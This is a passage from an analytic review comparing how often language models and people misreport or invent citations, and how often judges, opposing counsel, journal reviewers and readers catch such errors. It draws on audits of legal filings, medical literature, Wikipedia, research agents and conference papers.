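Only the number of citation errors that reviewers catch is known. If that number falls by a fifth, the models may be making a fifth fewer errors, or the share of errors that reviewers catch may have fallen by a fifth. The first explanation supports only the "rarer" part of the claim that model errors are becoming rarer but harder to spot, and the second supports only the "harder to spot" part.

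The number of filings written with AI is also unknown. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, and Liu and colleagues mention that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025, which makes a few hundred a quarter look small. But UNC Law Library notes that we see only cases where someone got caught and the court reported it. According to *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025), the true number is likely far higher, since nearly 70% of the lawyers Bloomberg Law surveyed use AI for research.

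The count also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) lists fabricated citations as the most common type, although misrepresented precedents are also frequent. A judge can establish that a case does not exist by searching for it and finding nothing. It is often debatable whether a lawyer has overstated what a real case supports, and the judge may reject the lawyer's argument without mentioning AI. Garner expects that as tools improve, a growing share of the errors in filed briefs will be of this older kind. Charlotin's numbers could then fall even if the number of misrepresented cases stayed the same or rose.

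Different ways of counting add further uncertainty. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively, according to UNC Law Library. A British tracker described in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October by counting both suspected and confirmed ones.

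Sometimes nobody can establish that AI was responsible for a citation error. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where they came from. *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that a commercial tracker nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident. Lawyers' denials of AI use are not always reliable, however. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court found that a lawyer's repeated denials were knowingly or recklessly false, according to Garner.

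### Opposing counsel as reviewers

A filed brief is more like a submitted manuscript than a published article, because only the lawyer's own side has checked it. The opponent and the judge review it after filing. Unlike the medical figure, an audit of filed briefs would therefore measure errors before outside review.

Those outside reviewers have stronger motives than a journal's. Above the Law calls adversaries the first line of defence against lawyers who cite cases that do not really support their arguments. To argue that a case does not apply, an opposing lawyer usually has to read it, and so checks the source. The lawyer's client pays for this work and benefits if it succeeds, whereas an unpaid journal reviewer gains nothing by finding the same error. Some judges also have citations checked routinely. Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, told Garner that law clerks begin with every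 brief by checking whether it quotes its authorities accurately and whether those authorities support the lawyers' claims.

Yet opposing lawyers can miss even invented cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, one side filed a brief with fabricated citations. The other side did not alert the court and apparently learned of the problem only when the court raised it. Verma notes that the judges therefore refused to award sanctions payable to the opposing lawyers. Those lawyers would have found the fabrications if they had looked up every case.

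Opponents also differ in how much they can check. People who represent themselves often lack access to commercial databases. Liu and colleagues found that courts consider opposing lawyers, clerks and judges badly placed to take over checks that the filer should have done. A lawyer with limited time will probably concentrate on the cases that could decide the dispute. An error in a background citation may be no more likely to attract attention in a brief than in a journal.

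This makes courts a promising place to compare human and AI errors, but the comparison has to start with the briefs rather than the decisions in which judges criticize them. Researchers could give lawyers the same assignments with and without AI, then check every citation against the case it cites. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Verma ran such a trial. Researchers could then give the briefs to opposing lawyers who did not know which had involved AI, and count how many errors of each kind those lawyers found.

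## Whether models misrepresent sources less often than people do

A writer can misreport only a source that exists, so a comparison of quotation errors by models and people has to exclude invented references. Very few references remain when a model answers from memory. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, asked three models for cited answers to questions in computer science and biomedicine without letting them search. Between 78% and 98% of the papers the models cited did not exist. Most of the real ones did not support the claims they were cited for, at least judging by their abstracts.

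Those models date from 2024, but models released in 2026 still invented about a third of the biomedical references that researchers requested. A model has a better chance of matching people when it can read the source as it writes. OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues built, takes passages from a store of 45 million papers and invented no references in the same test. The claim that models misrepresent sources less often than people do is therefore worth testing mainly on systems that search for documents or receive them from the user.

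### Conditions for a fair comparison

Ideally, researchers would give people and models the same task, define errors the same way, calculate error rates per the same unit, and hide from the graders who wrote each text. Most audits of models include no human writing, so readers compare the results with human error rates from other studies, which usually counted something else.

Comparing error rates can be especially misleading when they count different units. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, checked whether the sources that models cite in medical answers support what the answers claim, using SourceCheckup, a program they had introduced in a preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). The main result, as summarised by Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) in *Can Large Language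 Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, was that 50% to 90% of answers from the seven models tested were not fully supported. An answer makes many claims and fails if even one of them lacks support, so this result can't be compared directly with the 16.9% of quotations that are wrong in medical journals, even though it sounds several times worse.

If errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − error rate per claim)ⁿ, the same formula used for legal documents with 20 citations. At an error rate of 5% per claim, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. At the human rate of 16.9%, more than 97% of passages with 20 quotations would contain one, so medical journals would do worse on this measure than any of the seven models.

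The formula can also estimate the error rate per claim from the share of answers that fail, but only if we know how many claims each answer contains. If 50% to 90% of answers fail and each contains 20 claims, the error rate per claim is between 3% and 11%. With five claims per answer, it is between 13% and 37%. The same failure rate could therefore describe a model that is more accurate than the average medical author or one that is far less accurate. Errors probably also cluster, since a model that misunderstands a source may misreport it several times. For a given error rate, clustering leaves more answers free of errors, so the true rate per claim would be higher than the formula suggests.

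Wu and colleagues also measured individual statements, which allows a better comparison. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o wrote with web search lacked support.

Even with the right unit, the result depends on who or what checks the citations. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers from four mid-sized open models. The most lenient checker flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged about 18%. Three of the checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but when one of them flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

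Much of the increase came from false alarms:

measured rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose 5% of a model's citations are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the sound ones. The measured error rate is then 14%, and about two-thirds of the flagged citations are sound. Goo and colleagues found that reading only the start of each source also inflated the measured rate, by several times, because the supporting passage may come later.

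Correcting for a checker's mistakes afterwards is hard because its accuracy on one kind of text does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. On a set of 208 claims that people had labelled, the most lenient checker rejected 10% of the supported ones. If it had rejected the same share of supported sentences in the models' answers, the measured rate could not have been much below 10%, yet it was about 3% in the simplest setup. The labelled claims were evidently harder to judge than the models' sentences.

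### A blind comparison with Wikipedia

An experiment by Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, reported in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), came close to meeting these conditions. They built PaperQA2, which searches for papers, summarises the relevant passages, follows citations to further papers and writes an answer. They used it to produce WikiCrow, a collection of encyclopedia articles about human genes. For 240 genes that already had a proper Wikipedia article, they mixed statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles and put all the references in the same format. Four expert researchers then compared the statements with their cited sources without knowing which statements came from WikiCrow and which from Wikipedia.

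The experts graded 375 statements and judged that 13.5% of WikiCrow's had citations that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. WikiCrow also had fewer statements with no citation, 3.5% against 13.6%. Among statements with a citation, the group that studies of journals examine, the error rates were 13.9% for WikiCrow and 28.8% for Wikipedia.

This result favours the model, but it is weak evidence about models in general. PaperQA2's developers designed it for accuracy and tested it themselves. They expected GPT-4 to make many errors if it wrote such articles on its own. The experiment is also more than two years old, and newer systems work differently.

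Wikipedia's error rate in this test was well above the 16.9% for medical journal articles, so a system can be more accurate than Wikipedia without being more accurate than journal authors. WikiCrow's 13.9% is slightly below the journal figure, but the two rates use different units. A WikiCrow statement could contain several sentences and failed if any one of them was unsupported, which suggests that its error rate per claim was lower than 13.9%. However, the graders accepted claims that an undergraduate biology student would know, even if the cited source did not state them explicitly.

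The length of the statements could also have affected the comparison with Wikipedia. The researchers split Wikipedia's text at paragraph breaks, but split WikiCrow's at every list of references as well, to match Wikipedia's structure as closely as possible. If Wikipedia's statements still contained twice as many claims on average, the gap could arise even if both sources were equally accurate per claim. Doubling the length of a statement that fails 13.5% of the time would raise its failure rate to 25.2%, close to Wikipedia's 24.9%.

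Disagreement among the graders is less of a concern. At least two graders judged each of 40 statements, and they agreed on 31. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each statement, so their mistakes should have affected both groups about equally.

### Answers that experts prefer

Asai and colleagues compared OpenScholar with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on 108 questions that required a review of several papers. These experts spent almost an hour on each answer and did not use language models. Asai and colleagues describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with the experts'.

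OpenScholar's citation accuracy score was far from perfect on these questions, at 42.8 out of 100 with its own small model and 37.5 with GPT-4o. The score combines the share of statements that have adequate support with the share of citations that are both relevant and necessary. A missing or redundant citation lowers the score even if the text misreports nothing, so we cannot subtract it from 100 to get an error rate. OpenScholar and the experts could therefore score the same even if one made more quotation errors than the other.

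In the same study, 16 experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human-written ones 51% of the time when it used the small model and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. Its answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, and experts seemed to like how much they covered. In a sample of 59 explanations for these choices, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. Shortened GPT-4o answers still won or tied 75% of their comparisons, so length alone does not explain the preference.

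Experts preferred answers GPT-4o wrote without search to the human answers 32% of the time, although its citation score on these questions was 0.7 out of 100. Win rates therefore don't show whether models or people misrepresent sources less often.

### Audits of research agents in 2026

Many newer systems are *research agents*, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 77%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 54%.

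The failure rate of 23% to 61% came from a strict test, which may be part of why it looks much worse than the human record. A language model checked the claims and failed any it was uncertain about. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the citation was not meant to support. The researchers calibrated the checker by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, enough to expose gross mistakes but too few to establish the exact rate.

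*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical questions, separates serious errors from lesser ones, as the studies of journals do. It covers 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real works. According to one AI judge, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%. Citing the wrong paper is close to what the journal studies count as a major error, and major errors make up 8.0% of quotations in medical journals. DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate of the three models, cited the wrong paper 7.6% or 13.1% of the time, depending on the judge. That is near the human figure, even though the model was writing a first draft and the journal articles had been through review. The large share of partial support is harder to interpret, since an AI judge may rate support as partial where a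 person would see no error.

| Source | Text | Unit | Judge | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skarlinski and colleagues | WikiCrow | Cited statement | Blinded experts | 13.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with search | Statement | Automatic checker | About 30% |
| Goo and colleagues | Four open models | Citation | Five automatic checkers | 3–18% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | Claim | AI judge | 23–61% |
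| *OpenBioRQ* | Three open-weight models | Citation of a real work | Two AI judges | 11–16% |

The last row counts only citations to the wrong paper. The tasks and checkers differ too much for the table to be read as a ranking. Results outside the table vary just as widely. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites a study, DeepTRACE, in which the citation accuracy of research agents ranged from 40% to 80%.

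The variation seems to depend partly on how many sources a model handles at once. Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls. With a limit of 2, both models failed on about a fifth of their claims. With a limit of 150, GPT-5.4 failed on 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 42%, although nearly all their links still worked and led to relevant pages. Asai and colleagues found that a small Llama model also did worse as they gave it more passages, but the model they had trained for the task did not.

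Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems that each divide the work among several agents. One agent may summarise search results, another turns the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. In two of the systems, an agent summarised one document at a time and made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences. In the third, an agent summarised all the documents from a search together and made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

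These rates also include sentences that left out a necessary citation. In the third system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, and fewer than a third of those were claims unsupported by the material it had received. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a reference between the notes and the report. The automatic method behind these figures agreed with human judges on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

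*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a very small model and found that its faithfulness to a cited paper also depended on how much of the paper it was given. Even in the best case, about 42% of its cited claims lacked support. That figure is too specific to the model to compare with people, but people similarly misreport papers when they have read only the abstract.

On this evidence, a careful system that works from a few documents may well make fewer quotation errors than a typical journal author. Research agents that combine dozens of web pages mostly have higher measured error rates than people, and strict checking probably explains only some of the difference. Finding out how much would require a blind comparison with journal authors, using the same questions and graders.

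### Accurate quotations and inaccurate readings

In a study from late 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three current tools, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, direct access to 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They asked each tool to fill in a database with a supporting quotation from every article. People had already classified the articles in an earlier review, which the researchers withheld from the tools and compared with the tools' judgments.

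A program then searched for the quotations in the articles. All 100 from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code appeared word for word. NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101 quotations, and many of its page numbers were wrong. This doesn't show that the tools understood the articles, since a model can copy a sentence perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The tools did worse at judging what an article was about. They recognised all 18 articles that discussed the Spanish plume in depth. But of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing, Codex classified 79% as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. These are errors of emphasis, not quotation, but they could still mislead readers about how much research there is on a topic.

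Each tool also wrote a synthesis of the literature. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written each synthesis, gave them average ratings of 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness and mostly lower ratings for insight. In the section on where researchers agree, the wording of all three was more confident than the articles justified. One described an "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

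NotebookLM's synthesis contained two direct quotations, both with faulty citations. It attributed one to an article in which the sentence does not appear; the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. One synthesis described a warm current of air as bringing cooler air. Another described the plume as moist, although the original definition describes dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, so the model may have misled the reader while reporting its sources correctly.

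The experts did not grade a human-written synthesis alongside these three, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have made fewer such errors. One of the two experts had led the original review, whose classifications the test used as the correct answers.

### Whether the errors differ in kind

The exaggerated consensus suggests that models overgeneralise, but the comparison with Wikipedia suggests otherwise. Skarlinski and colleagues sorted the unsupported statements by cause. They found 12 reasoning errors in WikiCrow and 26 in Wikipedia, which included contradicting a source, extrapolating too far from it and making claims that none of the cited works supported. Another 10 errors in WikiCrow and 16 in Wikipedia were faulty attributions, in which a different source probably supported the statement or the citation was too broad. The categories are too coarse to isolate overgeneralisation,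 but the counts don't suggest that the model was more prone to it than Wikipedia's editors.

Faulty attribution may be a larger problem in research agents. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer, and concluded that the fault lay in connecting claims to sources rather than in reasoning. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe work by van Dort and Heuss that offers a possible explanation. In a model that retrieved documents, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model could therefore take a fact from one document, or from memory, and cite another document on the same subject.

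Models may also soften disagreement. In *Citing Less Critically*, the six models that filled in missing citations also wrote the sentences around them. Another model classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it. In the original papers, 19% of citation sentences were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' replacements. When the human sentence was contrasting, the replacement was supporting in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The reverse happened in only 3.6% to 7.6%.

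However, the models never saw the missing sentence or the paper it cited, so these replacements were not misreports. The models had little more to go on than the sentences before and after, and they chose their own papers, so a supporting sentence could accurately describe a different work. Some of the imbalance also reflects how often the models wrote supporting sentences anywhere. GPT-5.1 did so in 41% of cases overall but in only 29% of the places where the human author had been critical, so it picked up some of the criticism from the context even though it was more positive than people in general.

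To find out whether models turn criticism into support, researchers would have to give them the critical paper and ask them to describe it. In a related result mentioned by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI tools shifted the meaning of texts even when asked only to correct the grammar. But people also turn criticism into support, as systematic reviewers did with the commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale.

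## How often reviewers catch errors by people and by models

Reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers have tracked, whoever made them. In the largest experiment on journal reviewers, each reviewer found about three in ten of the major errors planted in a manuscript. When biology preprints with invented references were later published in journals, about 85% of those references remained. These figures don't show whether models' errors are harder to catch than people's, because the planted errors were flaws of method and the preprints' reviewers may never have looked up the references. None of the studies below tested the same reviewers on known errors by both people and models, so they don't settle the question.

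### Errors planted in manuscripts

Planting errors is the simplest way to get a text with a known number of them. Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers and received 221 reports. According to Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Whether reviewers saw the authors' names, had to sign their reports or knew they were in a study made no statistically significant difference.

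Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. They most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject a paper pointed it out.

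Two of the three groups in that trial received training after the first paper. They then found more major errors than the control group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes workshops that reviewers liked but that did not improve their reviews. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, summarised ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

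Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps. If three reviewers each caught 29% of the errors independently, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ = 64%

The real figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous flaws and miss the same obscure ones.

Reviewers probably catch an even smaller share of quotation errors, because an expert can spot a flaw in method from the manuscript alone but has to open the cited source to check a quotation. In published medical papers, 16.9% of quotations are wrong. If reviewers had caught 64% of quotation errors, 47% of the quotations in the submitted manuscripts would have been wrong, which is hard to believe.

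### Invented references that survived review

The largest body of evidence on models' errors concerns invented references, because software can search for them without judging what a source says. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Software looked for each title in two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of these.

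The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers' estimates of the rise above this baseline by August 2025 are:

| Archive | Contents | Excess over baseline | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
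| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Manual inspection suggested that the older unmatched references used as the baseline were mostly formatting problems and works missing from the databases, so the baseline does not show how often people cited works that never existed. The evidence linking invented references to language models is indirect, though fairly strong. Invented references were more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in individual papers with more of those signs.

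Screening by arXiv and journals removed few invented references. The researchers examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of invented references in these manuscripts was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the preprints' invented references remained.

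Subtracting these figures from 100 does not give detection rates. Moderators do not systematically audit reference lists. They reject manuscripts for other faults, which removes the references too. Authors also drop references during revision for reasons such as cutting a paragraph, so some of the 14.7% that disappeared before publication may also have gone unnoticed. To isolate detection, we would have to subtract the share of sound references that disappeared from the same papers. However, the journal figure leaves out preprints that were never published, and reviewers may have rejected some of those because of their references.

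Audits of conference papers differ on how common faulty references are. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked accepted papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and the security conference USENIX Security. It counted works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, but not minor errors such as a wrong year. Usually fewer than 1% of references had the errors it counted, but about 5% of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely errors. Some award-winning papers also contained likely errors.

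*GhostCite* covers 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences, including those two, and reports a much lower figure: only 1.61% of papers in 2025 had at least one invalid reference. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The *GhostCite* software compared only titles, so it would pass a real title with invented authors, which Russinovich and colleagues would count. False alarms in Russinovich and colleagues' count may explain more of the gap, because they sent unresolved cases to another automated search. For *GhostCite*, sixteen research assistants checked every reference the software flagged and cleared 71% of them.

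Other audits used narrower samples. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, where each paper had three to five reviewers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. It found no references with non-existent titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, including some whose titles paraphrased real ones. *Testing Our Foundations* identified 30 invented references in computing education papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them at the SIGCSE TS 2026 conference.

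CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit published in *The Lancet*. Researchers at Columbia University found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million. One paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

| Source | Papers | What counts | Papers affected |
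|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2024 | One or more invalid references | 0.89% |
| *GhostCite* | The same conferences, 2025 | One or more invalid references | 1.61% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Two or more non-existent works or largely wrong author lists | About 5% |
| Ansari | NeurIPS, 2025 | One or more invented references | About 1% |
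| Bienz and colleagues | Four computing conferences, 2025 | One or more non-existent titles | 3.7% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS, 2026 | One or more invented references | 2.3% |
| CIDRAP | Biomedical articles, 2025 | One or more invented references | 0.2% |

The biomedical figure looks surprisingly low. At the end of 2025, the Columbia team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 verified references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the 0.27% excess that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated for PubMed Central a few months earlier. The figure is probably low because the Columbia team started from references with an identifier, such as a number that links to a database record, and so may have missed invented references without one.

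Whatever their true number, these references all got past reviewers. When a reviewer spots an invented reference and the author removes it, the published paper contains no record of it. Sakai and colleagues therefore want conferences to release their review materials and rejected papers. Without them, nobody can work out what share of the errors reviewers caught.

Bad references also got past reviewers before language models were common. In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of the papers in *GhostCite* had an invalid reference. A 2022 security paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a well-known work on image recognition, probably because a website's citation button supplied it. The increase in 2025 could have happened without reviewers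 getting worse at spotting such references, since twice as many get through if authors submit twice as many and reviewers catch the same share.

### Why survival is weak evidence of camouflage

An invented reference can get past a reviewer because it looks convincing or because the reviewer never tried to find the work. For an existence check, we can separate the two:

detection rate = share of references looked up × share of errors that a lookup exposes

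If reviewers check few references, a low detection rate is weak evidence that the errors are hard to detect. In one 2025 paper on a type of bladder surgery, 60% of the 30 references checked in the *Lancet* audit did not exist. The references named real urologists and suited the paper's narrow topic, so they may have been hard to spot by reading. But a reviewer who looked up three of the 30 at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that did not exist.

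*LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that invented references are spread thinly over many papers, and in the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up three has a 6% chance of finding it. Even careful spot checks would therefore miss most invented references, including those that are obviously fake once looked up.

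Reviewers' own accounts also suggest that lookups are rare. In the *GhostCite* survey, the source of the 77% figure mentioned earlier, only 30 respondents answered as reviewers, and 24 of them had never suspected that a reference was fake. The sample is tiny, and people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys. When a reference seemed suspicious, 44.4% of respondents said they would check it privately or ignore it instead of reporting it.

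Authors could have caught the errors earlier. In the same survey, 41.5% of respondents copied reference details without checking them, and 17.3% of those who used AI tools cited papers that the tools suggested without reading them. Yet 91.5% said that authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations. An invented reference can get past both author and reviewer without a close look if the author assumes that the software is right and the reviewer assumes that the author has checked.

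However, NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, according to a statement quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), so the reviewers of the papers that Ansari studied had some reason to look. But a reviewer could follow that instruction without looking up every reference, by flagging only what seemed odd. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR has since hired GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, to check submissions for invented references.

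Reviewers decide which references to look up partly by which ones look suspicious, so they are probably less likely to check a convincing fake. This would make models' errors harder to detect than human errors by reading alone, if reviewers are less suspicious of models' invented references than of human citation errors. Audits of published papers cannot show whether this is true because they do not record what reviewers suspected.

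Invented references, the model error that has attracted the most attention, become easier to catch than ordinary human misquotations when a reviewer checks whether each reference exists. That check would catch nearly all the invented references and none of the misquotations.

Models, like people, misquote real works, and checking that the cited work exists doesn't catch these errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes them as more common than invented references and harder to detect. Whether models' citation errors are harder to detect than people's depends mainly on whether reviewers miss a model's misquotations more often than a person's. The fact that invented references get past reviewers is almost no evidence of that.

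### Problems with looking up references

Looking up references is simple until there are thousands to check. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes an automatic check of 5,514 references in survey papers on AI. The software could not verify 939 of them. It attributed 78.5% of these failures to garbled text, 16.4% to broken links and only 5.1% to references with no plausible match. About 48 references may therefore be invented, and a reviewer who followed up every failure would examine about 20 references for each of these.

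Software can do the first pass cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper. People still have to examine the flagged references, and the 16 *GhostCite* assistants took about a month to check 2,530 of them. Language models did this job badly in another *GhostCite* experiment, in which 13 models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references from the conference papers. On average, they recognised 46% of the invalid references and wrongly rejected 70% of the valid ones, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers had enabled web search through an outside service, which may not have given the models their usual tools.

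A second problem, which may grow with time, is that Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Once a few papers have cited an invented work, a search for it can return a result, and a hurried reviewer may take that as proof that the work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a steep increase since 2024 in references that appear in Google Scholar but match no real publication. Bienz and colleagues traced one missing paper to an incomplete document on ResearchGate, a website where researchers share their work. Someone had uploaded it on the submission deadline for the conference paper that cited it. Anyone who opened it would have seen bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and empty figures.

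### What readers notice

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how readers respond to citations when nobody tells them to look for errors. They asked 303 people to submit ten questions each and rate how trustworthy ChatGPT's answers were. Some participants saw answers without citations, while others saw one or five numbered links. The researchers gave some participants links to search results relevant to the answer, and gave others links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

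Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted answers with valid citations more than those with random ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when the participant moved the mouse over it, so until then a random citation looked the same as a valid one. Participants checked citations this way for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%).

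Those who checked also gave lower ratings. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that people monitor what they distrust. Some participants may also have lost trust because they saw an irrelevant address. Either way, the experiment measured trust, not detection. The participants were ordinary internet users reading answers of up to three sentences, with no human-written answers for comparison. The experiment still suggests that readers may treat the mere presence of a citation as evidence, which would make misquotations by both people and models harder to detect.

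Readers who do not check sources have to rely on cues in the text. Typos and awkward prose suggest carelessness. Uneven knowledge can be a warning too, as when a writer handles one topic confidently but misuses a basic term from another. A cue is useful only if it appears more often beside errors than beside sound claims. In an invented example, one citation in ten is wrong, and typos appear near 30% of the wrong citations but only 10% of the sound ones. A typo then raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%:

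(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.25

If a model writes equally clean prose whether or not it has understood the source, this cue disappears and the chance stays at 10%. This is the most plausible reason to expect a model's misquotations to be harder to spot by reading. How much it matters depends on how well the cues work for human writing, which none of these studies measured. Typing errors such as "Plyer v. Doe" are easy to spot, but they are bibliographic errors, not misquotations. Mogull's example about blood lead levels was a major misquotation in a clear sentence.

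Fluent prose no longer reliably indicates that a model found the sources. In the *GhostCite* survey, 75 of the 86 people who answered the question used AI tools in their research. Nearly half of these users had AI polish difficult paragraphs, and 29% had it polish almost every sentence. A person can misread a paper, write a clumsy sentence about it and have a model polish the sentence, removing the awkward wording that might have alerted a reviewer to the error. If human errors were once easier to spot than model errors, this polishing alone may be narrowing the difference.

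Invented references have their own cues, but most are visible only in large samples. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that their listed authors were 22.2% less likely to match a real publication profile. The names that did match belonged to researchers with 68.8% more publications than those listed in comparable real references. In many fields the last author is the most senior, but invented references follow this convention less closely. *GhostCite* gives a more obvious example from a 2025 NeurIPS paper, which cited "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the *Journal of Software Engineering*.

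Specialists may notice that a well-known colleague never wrote the cited paper, but other readers are more likely to find the famous name reassuring. Bienz and colleagues believe that reviewers cannot reliably detect such references by inspection. This seems right, but they did not test reviewers. They also found a link ending in a tag that showed it came from ChatGPT, in a paper whose authors had disclosed AI use only for grammar. The cited work was real, so the tag showed how the authors had found the source but did not point to an error.

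Reviewers could also learn to check references more carefully when the prose sounds like a model's, since papers with more signs of AI writing contain more invented references. They might then catch a larger share of models' errors than of human ones, but they might also raise more false alarms about careful authors who used AI only to improve their English.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give reviewers matched errors by people and by models, hide who wrote each passage, and measure detection separately for each of the three checks.

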